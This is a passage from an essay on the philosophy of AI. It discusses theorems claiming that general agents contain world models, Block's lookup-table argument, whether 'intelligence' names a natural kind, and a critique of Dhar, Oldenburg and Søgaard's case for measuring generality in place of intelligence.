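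*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't always see what state they are in. The agent's chance of achieving a goal must be more than half of the best possible chance. The extension makes it even clearer how thin the model can be. In a world where every state looks the same, an agent can do as well as possible on the goals used in the proof by making one calculated choice at the start and then moving at random. An observer can still extract a model of the world from the agent's choices, even though the agent can achieve a goal without detecting that it has done so.

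Chen and colleagues' definition of a world model is similarly undemanding. In a passage Ali Hasan quotes on Daily Nous, they say that having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. Hasan objects that this conflicts with Searle's argument and that they don't address the conflict. Block's table would also meet this standard, as long as its programmers had included questions about hypothetical situations.

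The theorem is more informative about systems that could exist. A table can hold the information by having an entry for every case, but a brain or a data centre has no room for that. If such a system can handle a very wide range of long goals, it must hold the same information in a much more compact form, which is the sort of thing Dowe wanted. This conclusion depends on the limit on storage as well as the theorem.

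It also shows less about transfer than its title suggests, because it covers new goals in one environment rather than the unfamiliar environments that the agency definition requires. Richens and Everitt showed in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its environment must have a model of what causes what, and Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to such changes requires strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. But a table that listed the right response to every change would satisfy the 2024 result too.

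### What remains of the question

People who hold the idleness claim say that the agency definition dissolves the question of "real" intelligence. This would be easiest to accept if we knew how a system would behave in every situation, as we do by stipulation with Block's table. But we see only a small sample of what a real system would do. KataGo looked superhuman for years before a program found the rings of stones that defeat it. How a system works is often the best guide to what it will do in situations nobody has tried, so even someone who cares only about performance has a reason to examine its mechanism.

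Others object that the definition describes something other than intelligence. Block considers the opposite complaint, that he has given "intelligence" a new meaning, and answers with an idea from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. A word such as "gold" refers to a natural kind, so a yellow metal can pass all the everyday tests for gold without being gold. If "intelligence" works the same way, people who define it by behaviour have defined its usual signs instead of intelligence itself.

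"Real" intelligence may not be a single thing. Desmond and Haslam, in *What is intelligent life?*, argue that intelligence is a label for a jumble of separate traits that helped our ancestors survive. They compare it to a rainbow, which is real but depends on where the observer stands. In their view, we see intelligence when someone solves a problem in a way we didn't expect, and we stop seeing it once we know how the solution works. Ants, for example, seem less clever when we learn that they are responding to pheromones.

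This would explain why people think so little of the table once they hear how it works. But finding out how something works can also raise our opinion of it. Desmond and Haslam describe jumping spiders that plan a complicated route to their prey and keep to it when the prey is out of sight. Learning that a spider does this with something like a mental map makes it seem cleverer. So Block's verdict probably reflects more than lost surprise. He is objecting to a particular mechanism, and a purely behavioural definition does seem to depart from the ordinary meaning of "intelligence". Carnap's method allows this if the new concept is more useful. Block complained in 1981 that nobody had given any reason to expect this one to be. That complaint is weaker now that tests of behaviour in unfamiliar games have shown real differences between systems that did equally well on puzzles.

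However, the agency definition is not purely behavioural. It replaces the question of whether a system is really intelligent with the questions of whether it really has the goal and whether the environment is really new to it. Disagreements about these can be just as persistent, and the accidental table shows that settling them wouldn't satisfy everyone. But they are easier to make progress on, because researchers can move the coin, swap the controls, keep the games secret or search the training data. There is no similar experiment to test whether something is "really" intelligent.

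*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) argues for dropping the word "intelligence" from AI evaluation and keeping only generality. They say that tests of intelligence rest on three assumptions: that we want systems that do well at many tasks, that a fixed set of tasks can represent intelligence, and that intelligence is a real property that explains success. They think only the first is needed. As evidence that the other two mislead, they report that models' scores on the ARC puzzles don't closely match people's preferences between models.

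They illustrate this with three engineers who build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. The engineer who aims for generality trains a robot on all three games and succeeds. The one who assumes a fixed set of tasks trains a robot on handball and badminton, and it fails at polo. The third looks for a single "athletic intelligence" behind all three games and doesn't find one. But the successful robot is the only one trained on polo alongside other games, so the example shows the benefit of practice more than that of generality. The example also assumes, without argument, that the third engineer fails.

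They formally define generality as a system's average performance over a distribution of tasks, which someone still has to choose, as with the weights in Legg and Hutter's formula. They add that an average can hide important differences, since one system may fail only at trivial tasks and another only at the hardest. They therefore also measure how widely a system's successes are spread over levels of difficulty, citing the measure by Hernández-Orallo and colleagues that separates generality from capability. But their formula differs from the original and can't distinguish such systems. It gives the same score to the steady agent, which solved only the easier half of the problems, and the upside-down agent, which solved only the harder half. The original measure would therefore be the better choice.

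Dropping the word does make the lookup table easier to deal with, because nobody has to decide whether to call it intelligent. The table has a perfect average over any set of tasks on its list, but an average over tasks takes no account of what a system has practised. Dhar and colleagues argue that testing on many tasks gives a stronger guarantee about new ones, but their proof assumes that the new tasks come from the same distribution as the old. If the woman were choosing between two robots with the same average to take to a strange town, she would still want to know whether either had been trained on that town.
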